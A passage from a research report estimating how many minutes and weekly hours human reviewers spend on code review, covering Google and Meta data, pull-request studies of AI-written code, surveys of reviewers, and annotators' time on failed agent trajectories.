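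The poor fit barely affects the mean, because the quicker half of changes accounts for less than 5% of authors' total time on the curve. But it shows that the true distribution isn't lognormal, and a similar misfit among the longest reviews would affect the mean a lot. If the curve were cut off at eight hours, the authors' mean would be only 37 minutes, much further from 60. This supports the higher estimate for reviewers, but only weakly, because authors have more reason than reviewers to spend days on a single change.

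The 60 minutes is a little uncertain. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) calls it an average in the abstract but later a median, citing Jaspan and colleagues. A median of 60 minutes for all changes would contradict the 13 minutes that Egelman and colleagues found. However, Jaspan and colleagues plot median times for authors who went through certification in a programming language, so the larger median may describe that group. If so, and if the "average" in the abstract comes from the same source, the test loses its value.

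The company's total review time gives a much cruder check on the estimated mean. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that Google's engineers send tens of thousands of changes through review every day, and that this takes thousands of developer-years per year. If there are 20,000 changes on each of 250 working days and a developer-year is 2,000 hours, 26 minutes per change for reviewers and 60 for authors add up to about 3,600 developer-years annually. The two medians give only about 700, too low to match the reported thousands. With 60,000 changes a day, however, even the medians would give about 2,100, so the total is compatible with the estimated mean but does little to confirm it.

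### A guard against hasty approval

Meta uses Eyeball Time mainly as a safeguard when it tests ways to speed up reviews. *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter article from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, describes an experiment in which Meta reminded reviewers about diffs that had waited more than 24 hours. Meta used Eyeball Time to check that the reminders did not lead to careless approvals.

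How well this works depends on which statistic Meta watches, which its post doesn't specify. On the curve fitted to Google's data, the faster half of reviews takes up only 2.6% of total review time. If reviewers approved those changes immediately without reading them, the mean would fall by less than 3%, and a few long disputes could hide the drop. The share of reviews under 15 seconds would show the problem far more clearly, because it would rise from about 10% to 50%.

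A fall in active time would have been a warning sign in the reminder experiment, but a rise can also be one, because a tool may be making reviewers' work harder. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, tested a system at Meta that writes a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. They tracked the time reviewers spent actively examining diffs separately from the time diffs spent in review. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5% longer, and the researchers found that reviewers were checking the AI's patches as well as the author's code. The slowdown disappeared once the patches were collapsed for reviewers and shown only to authors.

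Meta has also used the measure to help choose reviewers. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that suggests who should review a diff, based partly on how long each candidate has spent looking at the author's diffs in the review tool over the past 90 days. This assumes that time on screen indicates familiarity, which is a weaker assumption than that it indicates careful reading.

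### Company figures from 2025 and 2026

A non-exhaustive search for company logs from 2025 and 2026 found no figure in minutes for the active time reviewers spend on a change. Meta's recent results are percentages. Besides the 5% rise with AI patches, Paraspatki and colleagues report a 0.45% rise in reviewing time in a trial on more than 15,000 diffs that a model had rated among the riskiest 5%. Meta assigned an extra reviewer to each of these diffs and asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without an expert's approval. At Google's estimated mean of 26 minutes, a 0.45% rise would be seven seconds, but risky diffs at Meta may take far longer to review, so the actual increase in minutes is unknown.

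Without newer figures, people still use Google's older ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of evidence up to September 2026, uses the 60 minutes of authors' time as a reference point for the scale of code review. That figure is a poor substitute for reviewing time, because an agent that writes a change can also answer comments and revise the code, which may remove much of the 60 minutes from people's workload. The reviewers' 18 to 26 minutes remain and limit how many of the agent's changes people can check.

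## Pull-request records since AI agents began writing code

Pull-request records are plentiful for this period, though logs of reviewers' activity are scarce, and researchers have used the records to follow code review as agents took over much of the coding. The records show how much work reached reviewers and how much of it drew a visible response from a person, but not how long reviewers spent on it.

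### A firm that tripled its pull requests

The most detailed account comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit their use of commercial AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The share of changes that the company attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

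By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total grew so much that the percentages don't show how the number of reviews changed. The table converts them into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start of the period. These counts are rough because they are calculated as if the growth and the shares covered the same months.

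| Human review | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. This fits the study's finding that the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout. Silent approvals nearly tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

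He et al. estimate that the load per reviewer about doubled, which matches the growth in all pull requests divided by the growth in reviewers. Counting only pull requests that a person reviewed, the load grew by a factor of about 1.6. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. The mean rose proportionally much less, from about 247 lines to 288, calculated by dividing the lines each developer changed by the number of pull requests.

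The company was unusually well placed to adopt AI, with generous budgets and many new repositories, so other companies may see smaller increases in volume. The fall in human review also depended on the company's decision, late in the period, to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

### What the extra 20% measures

AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge or closure. A raw comparison would be misleading, because AI-labelled changes were larger (a median of 66 lines against 41 after the June 2025 announcement) and became common just as reviewers got busier. He and colleagues therefore used a regression that compares pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusts for size:

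```
log(1 + elapsed time) = author's baseline + month's baseline
                        + b × AI label
                        + c1 × log(1 + lines changed)
                        + c2 × log(1 + files changed)
```

The author's baseline allows for people whose changes always take longer, and the month's baseline allows for queues that slow everyone down. The AI label is 1 or 0, so b is the remaining difference between labelled and unlabelled changes. For the time after the first review, b was 0.181. Since the outcome is a logarithm, the multiplier is e^0.181, or about 1.20. The researchers ran the same model on each phase of a pull request:

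| Phase, after June 2025 | AI-labelled changes against others |
|---|---|
| First commit to opening the pull request | 3% shorter |
| Opening to first human review | 15% longer |
| First human review to merge or closure | 20% longer |
| Whole cycle | 22% longer |

The figure for the whole cycle can exceed those for all three phases because the model averages logarithms, not hours.

All four rows measure elapsed time, and the third, from first review to merge, can exclude the reviewer's reading entirely. In the delivery example, the colleague's first recorded response was the approval at ten. If the author merged the fix at 10:01, the time from first review to merge was one minute, and all the reading happened before that minute began. When a change needs several rounds of review, the interval includes some reading but also nights, meetings, automated tests and the author's revisions.

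AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments, without more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. More engaged reviewers might take longer, but authors who run several agents at once might also take longer to answer comments. The company did not assign the label at random, and labelled changes may be more complex in ways that line and file counts miss, so the regression doesn't establish that AI authorship caused the delay.

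### Agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source records cover thousands of projects. Three recent studies use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, first described in July 2025, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Many were in projects where reviews may be rare for everyone, so the researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories that had both. The last row of the table combines their counts for reviews by people alone and by people with AI.

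| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared repositories, agents' changes were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's changes, and people took part in reviewing about the same share of each. Most of the 61% therefore seems to reflect which repositories agents worked in. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's changes. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "looks good" as well as technical criticism, so counting all human participation as review overstates how much reviewing people did.

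Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *On Autopilot?*. They distinguished between changes that an agent submitted from its own account and changes that a person submitted after working with an agent. Among merged changes that people submitted after working with an agent, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone but the author and bots. The figure was 19.8% for changes that people submitted without a known agent, and less than 2% for merged changes from agents' own accounts, based on the paper's counts.

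Part of this spread probably comes from who is recorded as the author. A person who gives an agent a task is recorded as an outside reviewer if the agent submits the change, but their review is not recorded if they submit the change under their own name. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people used agents for easy tasks, though they did not test this.

Some pull requests merged too soon after opening for anyone to have reviewed them in between. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, report that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged within a minute of opening. The median size of these changes was 68 lines. Reading that many lines in a minute would mean more than 4,000 lines an hour, over four times the speed at which SmartBear doubts that a reviewer is looking at the code. Almost all the instant merges involved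 OpenAI's Codex, for which 42.9% of pull requests merged within a minute, compared with 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. This difference suggests that the way people used each tool matters a lot. Codex users may have read the changes before opening the pull requests, or not read them at all.

The "review effort" in the paper's title is also a count of reviews and comments, including those from bots, so it can rise even when people spend no more time reviewing the change.

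### Time spent checking an assistant's output

An early trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured some of the checking that happens before a pull request is opened. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut the time by 20%.

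The researchers watched 74 recordings of the developers' screens, covering 84 hours of work, and labelled each activity to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Tasks in the trial took two hours on average, so reviewing and cleaning up took roughly 11 minutes per task.

This is active time, so it is more direct evidence than anything in the pull-request records. But it is the author's time, including time spent repairing the code, and it excludes a colleague's later review. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some of this time on code that never reached a pull request.

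The 9% is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and still wrote much of the code themselves. Someone who gives an agent a whole task types less and has more code to check, so the share could be much higher, or lower if they submit the result without reading it.

### Fewer comments on larger changes

The number of comments on a human-reviewed change roughly indicates how much reviewers respond to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes testing whether developers understand the work they are responsible for, but it also tracks comments in 2,135 open-source repositories connected with AI development. It compares early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 and separately examines changes with detectable signs of AI use.

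| Merged, human-reviewed changes | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per change | Comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

The first column comes from the paper, and the other two follow from its counts of changes and lines. Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so most of the drop per line comes from larger changes. Some of the added lines may have needed no reading, because the line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects.

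Changes with and without detected AI use drew almost the same number of comments each, but reviewers may still treat AI-written and human-written code differently, because the group without detected use contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. Some tools leave no marker by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the markers that others leave. The set of repositories also grew over the period, but comments per 1,000 lines fell by similar proportions in the 332 that were active throughout.

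The share of changes with a human review held up better than the number of comments. It stayed near 80% for changes without detected AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with it. That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. The researchers chose the accounts by volume and did not check whether AI wrote their changes.

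Other evidence suggests that people discuss agents' code at greater length once they raise a point. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each about a specific block of changed code. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and approving code without comment creates no conversation. A longer exchange may also mean that the agent misunderstood the first comment. The 11.8% can't be converted into reviewing time, because a round might take ten seconds or half an hour.

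### Whether people now review faster

At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and most of the changes still merged. This doesn't necessarily mean that people now review code in half the time.

The company's records don't support that conclusion. Part of the increase never reached a human reviewer, and nobody measured how many hours reviewers worked. Developers who write less code by hand can spend more of the day reviewing. The time between a developer's first and last recorded activity each day also grew by about 40 minutes after they adopted AI, though that activity includes writing code as well as reviewing it.

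Judging by elapsed times, careful review even seems to have slowed. Before the rise in volume, 90% of merged pull requests with a written human comment finished within about 63 hours. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more skipped this kind of review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, who did not review each change any faster.

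Reviewers may still spend fewer minutes on the changes they do see, but that could be because they pay less attention rather than because they have become more efficient. The growth in silent approvals is consistent with reduced attention, as is an OpenAI researcher's statement, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that he barely looks at raw code any more. But silent approvals alone can't prove it. Proving it would require measuring reviewers' active time or testing whether they notice known defects.

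Easier changes would also need less time and fewer comments. The open-source changes that merged within a minute were plausibly easier, but there is little sign that the company's changes became easier overall. Changes of ten lines or fewer fell from 31% of the total to 22%, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. The changes that skipped human review may still have been the simpler ones. Checking this would require comparing the size and type of changes with and without human review.

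Automated reviewers may have taken over part of the review work. In the inspections at Lucent, 60% of recorded issues led to changes in style or readability. If an AI reviewer handles such issues first, people can write far fewer comments while still looking for serious defects as carefully as before. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations in their sample, which was limited to projects that used such tools often. But developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. Automated comments may therefore also create some work, because someone has to decide which to ignore.

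None of these studies compares active review minutes on changes of similar size and difficulty, or checks whether reviewers still catch the same share of problems. A study would have to do both to show that review had become faster, so these records give no reason to lower the 18 to 26 minutes per change estimated from Google's data.

### Merge and revert rates

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality after the company's reviews became lighter. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total.

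The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality when the standard for merging may have changed. If reviewers approved everything without reading it, the rate would rise. A fairly steady rate could reflect good code and careful review, or worse code and more lenient review.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but their share of pull requests is easy to misread. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and their share fell only because total pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. In the regression, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means that developers rarely used AI-labelled changes to undo earlier work. The regression does not measure how often developers later had to undo an AI-labelled change.

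The researchers came closer to that question by checking whether authors soon had to repair their own AI-labelled changes. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature. After adjusting for this higher overall activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The data did not show which files each change touched, so a bug fix might have addressed an unrelated fault.

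These measures also count only problems that someone notices and acts on within the study period. If an agent had written the delivery fix with the wrong comparison sign, customers would complain and a developer would correct it. But if the agent had also copied the database password into a log file, the shop would keep working, so nobody would have a reason to revert the change.

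## Hours that reviewers report in surveys

In surveys, developers usually report spending three to five hours a week on review, alongside their own coding. Researchers ask developers because pull-request records show how much work reaches reviewers but not how many hours they have for it. Developers also say they check AI-written changes differently, which affects how much they can review in those hours.

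### Weekly reviewing hours

Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a European bank between December 2024 and November 2025. The median answer was about three hours of code review a week. The middle half of the answers ranged from two to six hours, and the highest was 16. These figures imply a mean between about 2.75 and 6.75 hours. If the mean were four hours, 100 developers would supply 400 hours of review a week, as much as ten people reviewing full time.

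Google's figures are similar, though they come from activity logs. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) found in *Modern Code Review* that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6. If these figures predate the logging change that added about two hours a week to each engineer's recorded time, the true average was closer to five hours.

The same paper's figures allow a rough check on the minutes per change. More than 25,000 developers made about 20,000 changes each workday, or 100,000 a week. If all 25,000 each reviewed for 3.2 hours a week, they spent 80,000 hours, or 48 minutes per change. That is well above the 18 to 26 minutes estimated from Google's percentiles. But the 3.2-hour average may leave out developers who reviewed nothing. If only half of the 25,000 reviewed, the estimate falls to 24 minutes.

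The averages for Microsoft and open source have a weaker basis. *ReviewRanker* (Mahbub, Arafat and colleagues, 2023) gives four hours a week for Microsoft developers and five for open-source developers. These figures appear to come from a survey in *Process Aspects and Social Dynamics of Contemporary Code Review* (Bosu, Carver and colleagues, 2017). *ReviewRanker* may not be a reliable source for them, because it also says Microsoft developers pay more attention to relationships than open-source developers do. Bosu's dissertation, *Contemporary peer code review practices and associated benefits*, reports that open-source reviewers relied more on the author's reputation and their relationship with the author, while Microsoft reviewers focused on expertise and expected effort. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) cites a higher average of 6.4 hours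 a week from earlier research.

In the largest recent survey, the median respondent reported an even higher figure, 6 to 10 hours a week. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The company may be Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work, but the result doesn't show that reviewing time has doubled from the older four hours. The researchers invited only people who had commented in the company's code repositories within the previous six weeks, which excludes developers who rarely review and whose short hours would lower the median.

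| Group | Weekly hours | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Google developers, published 2018 | Mean 3.2, median 2.6 | Activity logs |
| Microsoft developers, published 2017 | Mean 4 | Survey, second-hand |
| Open-source developers, published 2017 | Mean 5 | Survey, second-hand |
| Developers at five companies, 2024–25 | Median about 3 | Survey |
| Research software engineers, published 2025 | 84% spend up to 5 | Survey, 61 people |
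| Recent commenters at one company, 2026 | Median 6–10 | Survey |

Review hours also vary a lot within one workplace. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists the weekly review hours of ten developers in a single company department. They averaged four hours, but one reported 45 minutes and another 5 to 10 hours. A few people can therefore account for much of a team's reviewing time.

Most reviewers spread their hours over the week. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of 1,355 reviewers from 67 countries, 58% reviewed code daily and 27% weekly. Four hours of review a week, spread over five days, is 48 minutes a day, which is below the 60-to-90-minute limit on a single session. Other work seems to limit an ordinary developer's reviewing time before tiredness does.

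### Errors in reported hours

People are bad at timing even a single review, as SmartBear's unreliable stopwatch records showed. Estimating a weekly average is harder, because respondents have to remember many short reviews and add up the time each took. AI tools may make this harder still, since the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

The surveys also asked different questions. Dorner and colleagues asked about time spent "on code review", which a developer could take to include answering comments on their own code. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* asked only about reviewing other people's code, but its answer bands have a gap between five and six hours, and exactly ten hours fits two of them. The 84% who spend up to five hours a week include people who review for ten minutes.

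The reported hours also depend on who replied. The research software survey reached people through newsletters, Slack channels and social media, so nobody knows how many saw it without responding. About 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed gave usable responses. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager than others to answer a survey about code review, or too busy to answer it.

Google's logged 3.2 hours a week and the self-reported 6.4 come from different groups, and Google's log misses some reviewing, so the gap between them doesn't show that people double their hours when asked. The size and direction of the error in self-reports remain unknown, and measuring them would require weekly estimates and good logs from the same people.

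### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and by email from open-source projects, some known to receive changes from AI agents. Most respondents (78%) had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

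Respondents ranked eight review activities from the one that took most of their time (1) to the one that took least (8). Running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes (fifth, with an average rank of 4.91) than for people's changes (seventh, at 5.98). Writing feedback ranked last for AI-written changes, at 6.06, compared with 5.25 for people's. Understanding the change's purpose from its description also ranked lower for AI-written changes, at 4.01 compared with 2.98, while reasoning about complicated logic averaged 3.18 for both.

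These ranks show the order of the activities but not how many minutes each takes. For example, a reviewer might spend ten minutes on a colleague's description, six on the logic and four on running the code. For an agent's change, the same reviewer might spend three minutes on the description and the same time as before on the rest. Running the code would rise from third place to second, even though it still takes four minutes and the whole review has shrunk from 20 minutes to 13. The ranks would also stay the same if every activity took twice as long.

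Other answers suggest that reviewers want to check more. For AI-written changes, 61% said they required more evidence before approving. The share who would block a change if they couldn't resolve a doubt in time rose from 19% to 44%. The share who would rewrite part of the logic themselves to verify it rose from 11% to 21%, and rewriting can take much longer than reading.

However, what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. At the company that tripled its pull requests, silent approvals grew much faster than reviews with written comments.

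Newman and colleagues' survey fits that company's records better. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% of those asked said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. Fewer than 320 people answered that question, because the survey gave different questions to different respondents. Reviewers may well want stronger evidence for AI-written code but have less time to gather it.

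### Reasons to put off, shorten or hand over a review

Reviewers don't seem to refuse changes just because AI wrote them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, probably the same respondents as in their other paper. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, had a reason grounded in the project, and came with testing beyond the standard automated checks. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, they were more likely to defer the change, pass it to someone else, audit it or reject it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who gave it for human-written changes.

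The reasons to cut a review short, rather than decline it early, have more to do with workload. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and all 24 had trouble keeping up. In the survey, 47% said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 41% said they had felt pressure to go faster. More than half found reviewing more mentally draining than before. One interviewee said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

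Reviewers also find it harder to decide which reviews can safely be short. They used to go more quickly through the work of colleagues whose code was usually sound. One interviewee said he can no longer do this when he can't tell how closely the author has checked the AI's output, so every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked how they used it, 79% used it to help them understand a change, 25% to prioritise parts of a change, and 23% to post comments that they didn't edit. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews faster, but those who used it for review were slightly more likely to have difficulty keeping up, perhaps because a heavy load had led them to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone.

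### Changes of 800 lines

Reviewers also say they will accept much larger changes than inspection studies recommend. Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 people in September and October 2022, 39 from industry and 36 from open source, mainly through social media and project mailing lists. The median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines, with no significant difference between the two groups.

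That is twice SmartBear's maximum of 400 lines and far above the guidelines that Kudrjavets and Rastogi collected. Google describes 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large, and a change to the Linux kernel's stable releases can be at most 100 lines.

At the 200 lines an hour that the PSP recommends, an 800-line change takes four hours to review, about as much time as an average developer spends reviewing in a week. At SmartBear's recommended maximum of 500 lines an hour, it takes 1.6 hours.

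The survey asked what size was acceptable, though, and a reviewer can find a change's size acceptable without expecting to find most of its defects. It also asked about review speed in general, so respondents may have been thinking of the delay from splitting a change into several reviews. They also answered before agents wrote many of the changes. The 800 lines are best read as a limit on what reviewers will tolerate, and are weak evidence of how much someone can check well.

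### Whether a dedicated auditor could review for longer

People employed only to review agents' work might sustain more than four hours of reviewing a week, because they wouldn't have to fit it around coding, as developers do. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" Employers may also reward coding more than reviewing. Another interviewee mentioned pressure to merge three pull requests a week. Only about half of the respondents to Kudrjavets and Rastogi's survey thought moving code through review faster helped their careers.

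A dedicated auditor would have neither problem, but tiredness could limit their hours instead. Three 90-minute sessions a day would total 22.5 hours a week, more than five times the usual figure. But the session limit comes from studies of single sessions, which didn't measure how well people read in the third session of the day or after months of such work. Auditors who write no code could also become less familiar with it and need more set-up time for each review.

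A non-exhaustive search found no study that measures how many hours of review a dedicated auditor can sustain. The closest data come from Graphite, which sells code-review tools. It found that 24% of active reviewers merged no pull requests of their own in a typical week. These reviewers were more common in larger companies and reviewed less often than developers who also merged code. But Graphite counted reviews, not hours, and many of these reviewers may have been managers or architects with plenty of other work. One of Dorner and colleagues' respondents reported 16 hours a week, which suggests that some people can review for two full days a week, but there is no evidence of how many problems they catch by the end of the second day.

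## Effort that annotators and investigators report for agent trajectories

The closest thing to a measured review time for trajectories comes from research projects in which people label agent runs, usually by marking the step where a failed run went wrong. These annotators read the record, make a judgement and write down the evidence, which is much of what an auditor would do. A non-exhaustive search of projects from 2026 found only one that states how long this takes, typically 30 to 40 minutes.

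### Half an hour to find one root cause

The figure comes from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs. The agents' tasks included fixing software, planning trips and using websites. The average run had 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, a widely used 2025 collection of failed runs.

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled the runs. For each run, they read the task, the complete record and the result of the automatic evaluation. They then named the agent responsible and the root-cause step, meaning the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that was still unrepaired when the run ended. They had to justify their choice with evidence from the record. A language model wrote factual summaries to help them navigate the record, but it didn't suggest causes.

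Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they measured the 30 to 40 minutes, or whether "typical" means a mean or a median. They presumably mean the time one annotator spent on one run. The figure is best treated as an estimate of active reviewing time. For a run of average length, it works out to 12 to 15 seconds per step.

The annotators made 1,343 complete submissions in the main round. At 30 to 40 minutes per submission, they spent roughly 670 to 900 hours in total, or 31 to 41 hours each. These figures exclude a training round on 100 runs, the time two experts spent settling disagreements, and a final check of every run, so each finished label took more than 30 to 40 minutes of staff time.

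One of the runs shows why a reader can't go much faster. A user asked for a three-day trip for one person on a $1,200 budget, and the run took 223 steps. From step 73, the accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as if they covered two nights. Another agent later approved the budget, and a manager corrected a separate sum, but the lodging price stayed wrong. The final plan listed the chosen apartment without a price.

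To find this error, a reader has to know that prices in this dataset are per night, which the search results did not mention. Two nights therefore cost $634 instead of $317. With $596 for flights, the trip comes to $1,230 before food or local transport. A reader who saw only the final plan or only step 73 would have no reason to object to it.

Annotators often disagreed about the root cause even after reading the whole record. Zhang and colleagues had labels from more than one person for 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two people chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

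Many of these disagreements were about what had gone wrong as well as which step to mark. Pairs who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs who blamed different agents. Across all pairs, exact agreement was lower in the training round, at 24.7%. Practice may explain the improvement, although the two rounds used different runs.

Agreement also limits how accurate the annotators can have been. If each run has a single correct root-cause step, two people who choose different steps can't both be right. The average annotator was therefore right at most 70% of the time (40.3% plus half of 59.7%). That would require every shared answer and one answer in every disagreeing pair to be correct. The real figure could be much lower, because two people can agree on the wrong step.

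### Checking every step

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding task in the pilot study in *TRAJDEBUG*. Three computer-science undergraduates inspected all 1,373 steps of 50 failed runs and marked each error they found. They had to cite specific evidence, such as a task requirement that the step violated, and the researchers rejected vague reasons like "the agent seems off-track". A step counted as an error only if all three marked it.

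The students found 381 errors by this standard, or 7.6 per run. Their agreement was 0.538 on a scale called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most steps are not errors. If two people each marked a random 20% of steps as errors, they would still agree on 68% of steps (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they instead agreed on 85%, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Raw agreement can therefore be much higher than a kappa like the students'.

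Chance matters far less when each person picks one step out of 156, because two random picks would rarely match. So the 40.3% exact agreement in *LongRCA Bench* is roughly equivalent to a kappa of 0.4.

The students then classified the 331 errors that were not the main cause of failure by what happened to them. They judged that the agent later repaired 205, that 104 persisted to the end, and that 22 were never repaired but did no harm. Agreement on these labels was only 0.378. It's harder to judge whether an error mattered than to notice it, because the reader has to follow its consequences through the rest of the run.

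We found no reported time for this pilot. The 30 to 40 minutes in *LongRCA Bench* can't be used as an estimate for it, because finding one root cause doesn't require writing a reason for every smaller mistake.

### Ways to save annotators' time

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had even more text to read for *SearchAuditor*, in which they labelled 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. The runs averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens each, and a run of that length would take several hours to read in full at an ordinary speed. The medians were lower, at 43 messages and 39,400 tokens, but a tenth of the runs had 152,000 tokens or more. The agents' tools returned about three-quarters of the text, mostly from web pages.

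The researchers considered reading each run from beginning to end without guidance too slow, so they used Claude Opus 4.6 to pre-screen the runs. The model received the question, the agent's answer, the correct answer and the complete run. It proposed a few regions where the error might be, with a reason and a suggested error type for each. One of four annotators from the author team then checked the proposals against the record and could correct, move or discard them.

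The four people divided the runs, so each labelled about 311 if the shares were equal. They also wrote an explanation of the failure, a suggested repair, and three to five criteria for judging other repairs. Only one person labelled each run, so there is no agreement figure, and no second reader could catch a wrong proposal that an annotator had accepted.

Annotators also opened more runs than the number of finished labels suggests. They started with 1,674 failed runs and discarded 431, about a quarter, so they opened about 1.35 runs for every label they kept. Some of the discarded runs had acceptable answers that the automatic evaluator had wrongly rejected. Others had incomplete records, or several equally serious errors, so no single step was to blame. The discarded runs may have taken longer than average because they were harder to judge.

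In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) saved time in a different way, by having the same person label every attempt at a task, from up to 15 combinations of model and agent software. Once annotators understood a task, they could compare the attempts and recognise mistakes they had already seen. The annotators, who were also the paper's authors, had a reference solution and could check unclear cases in the agents' working environment.

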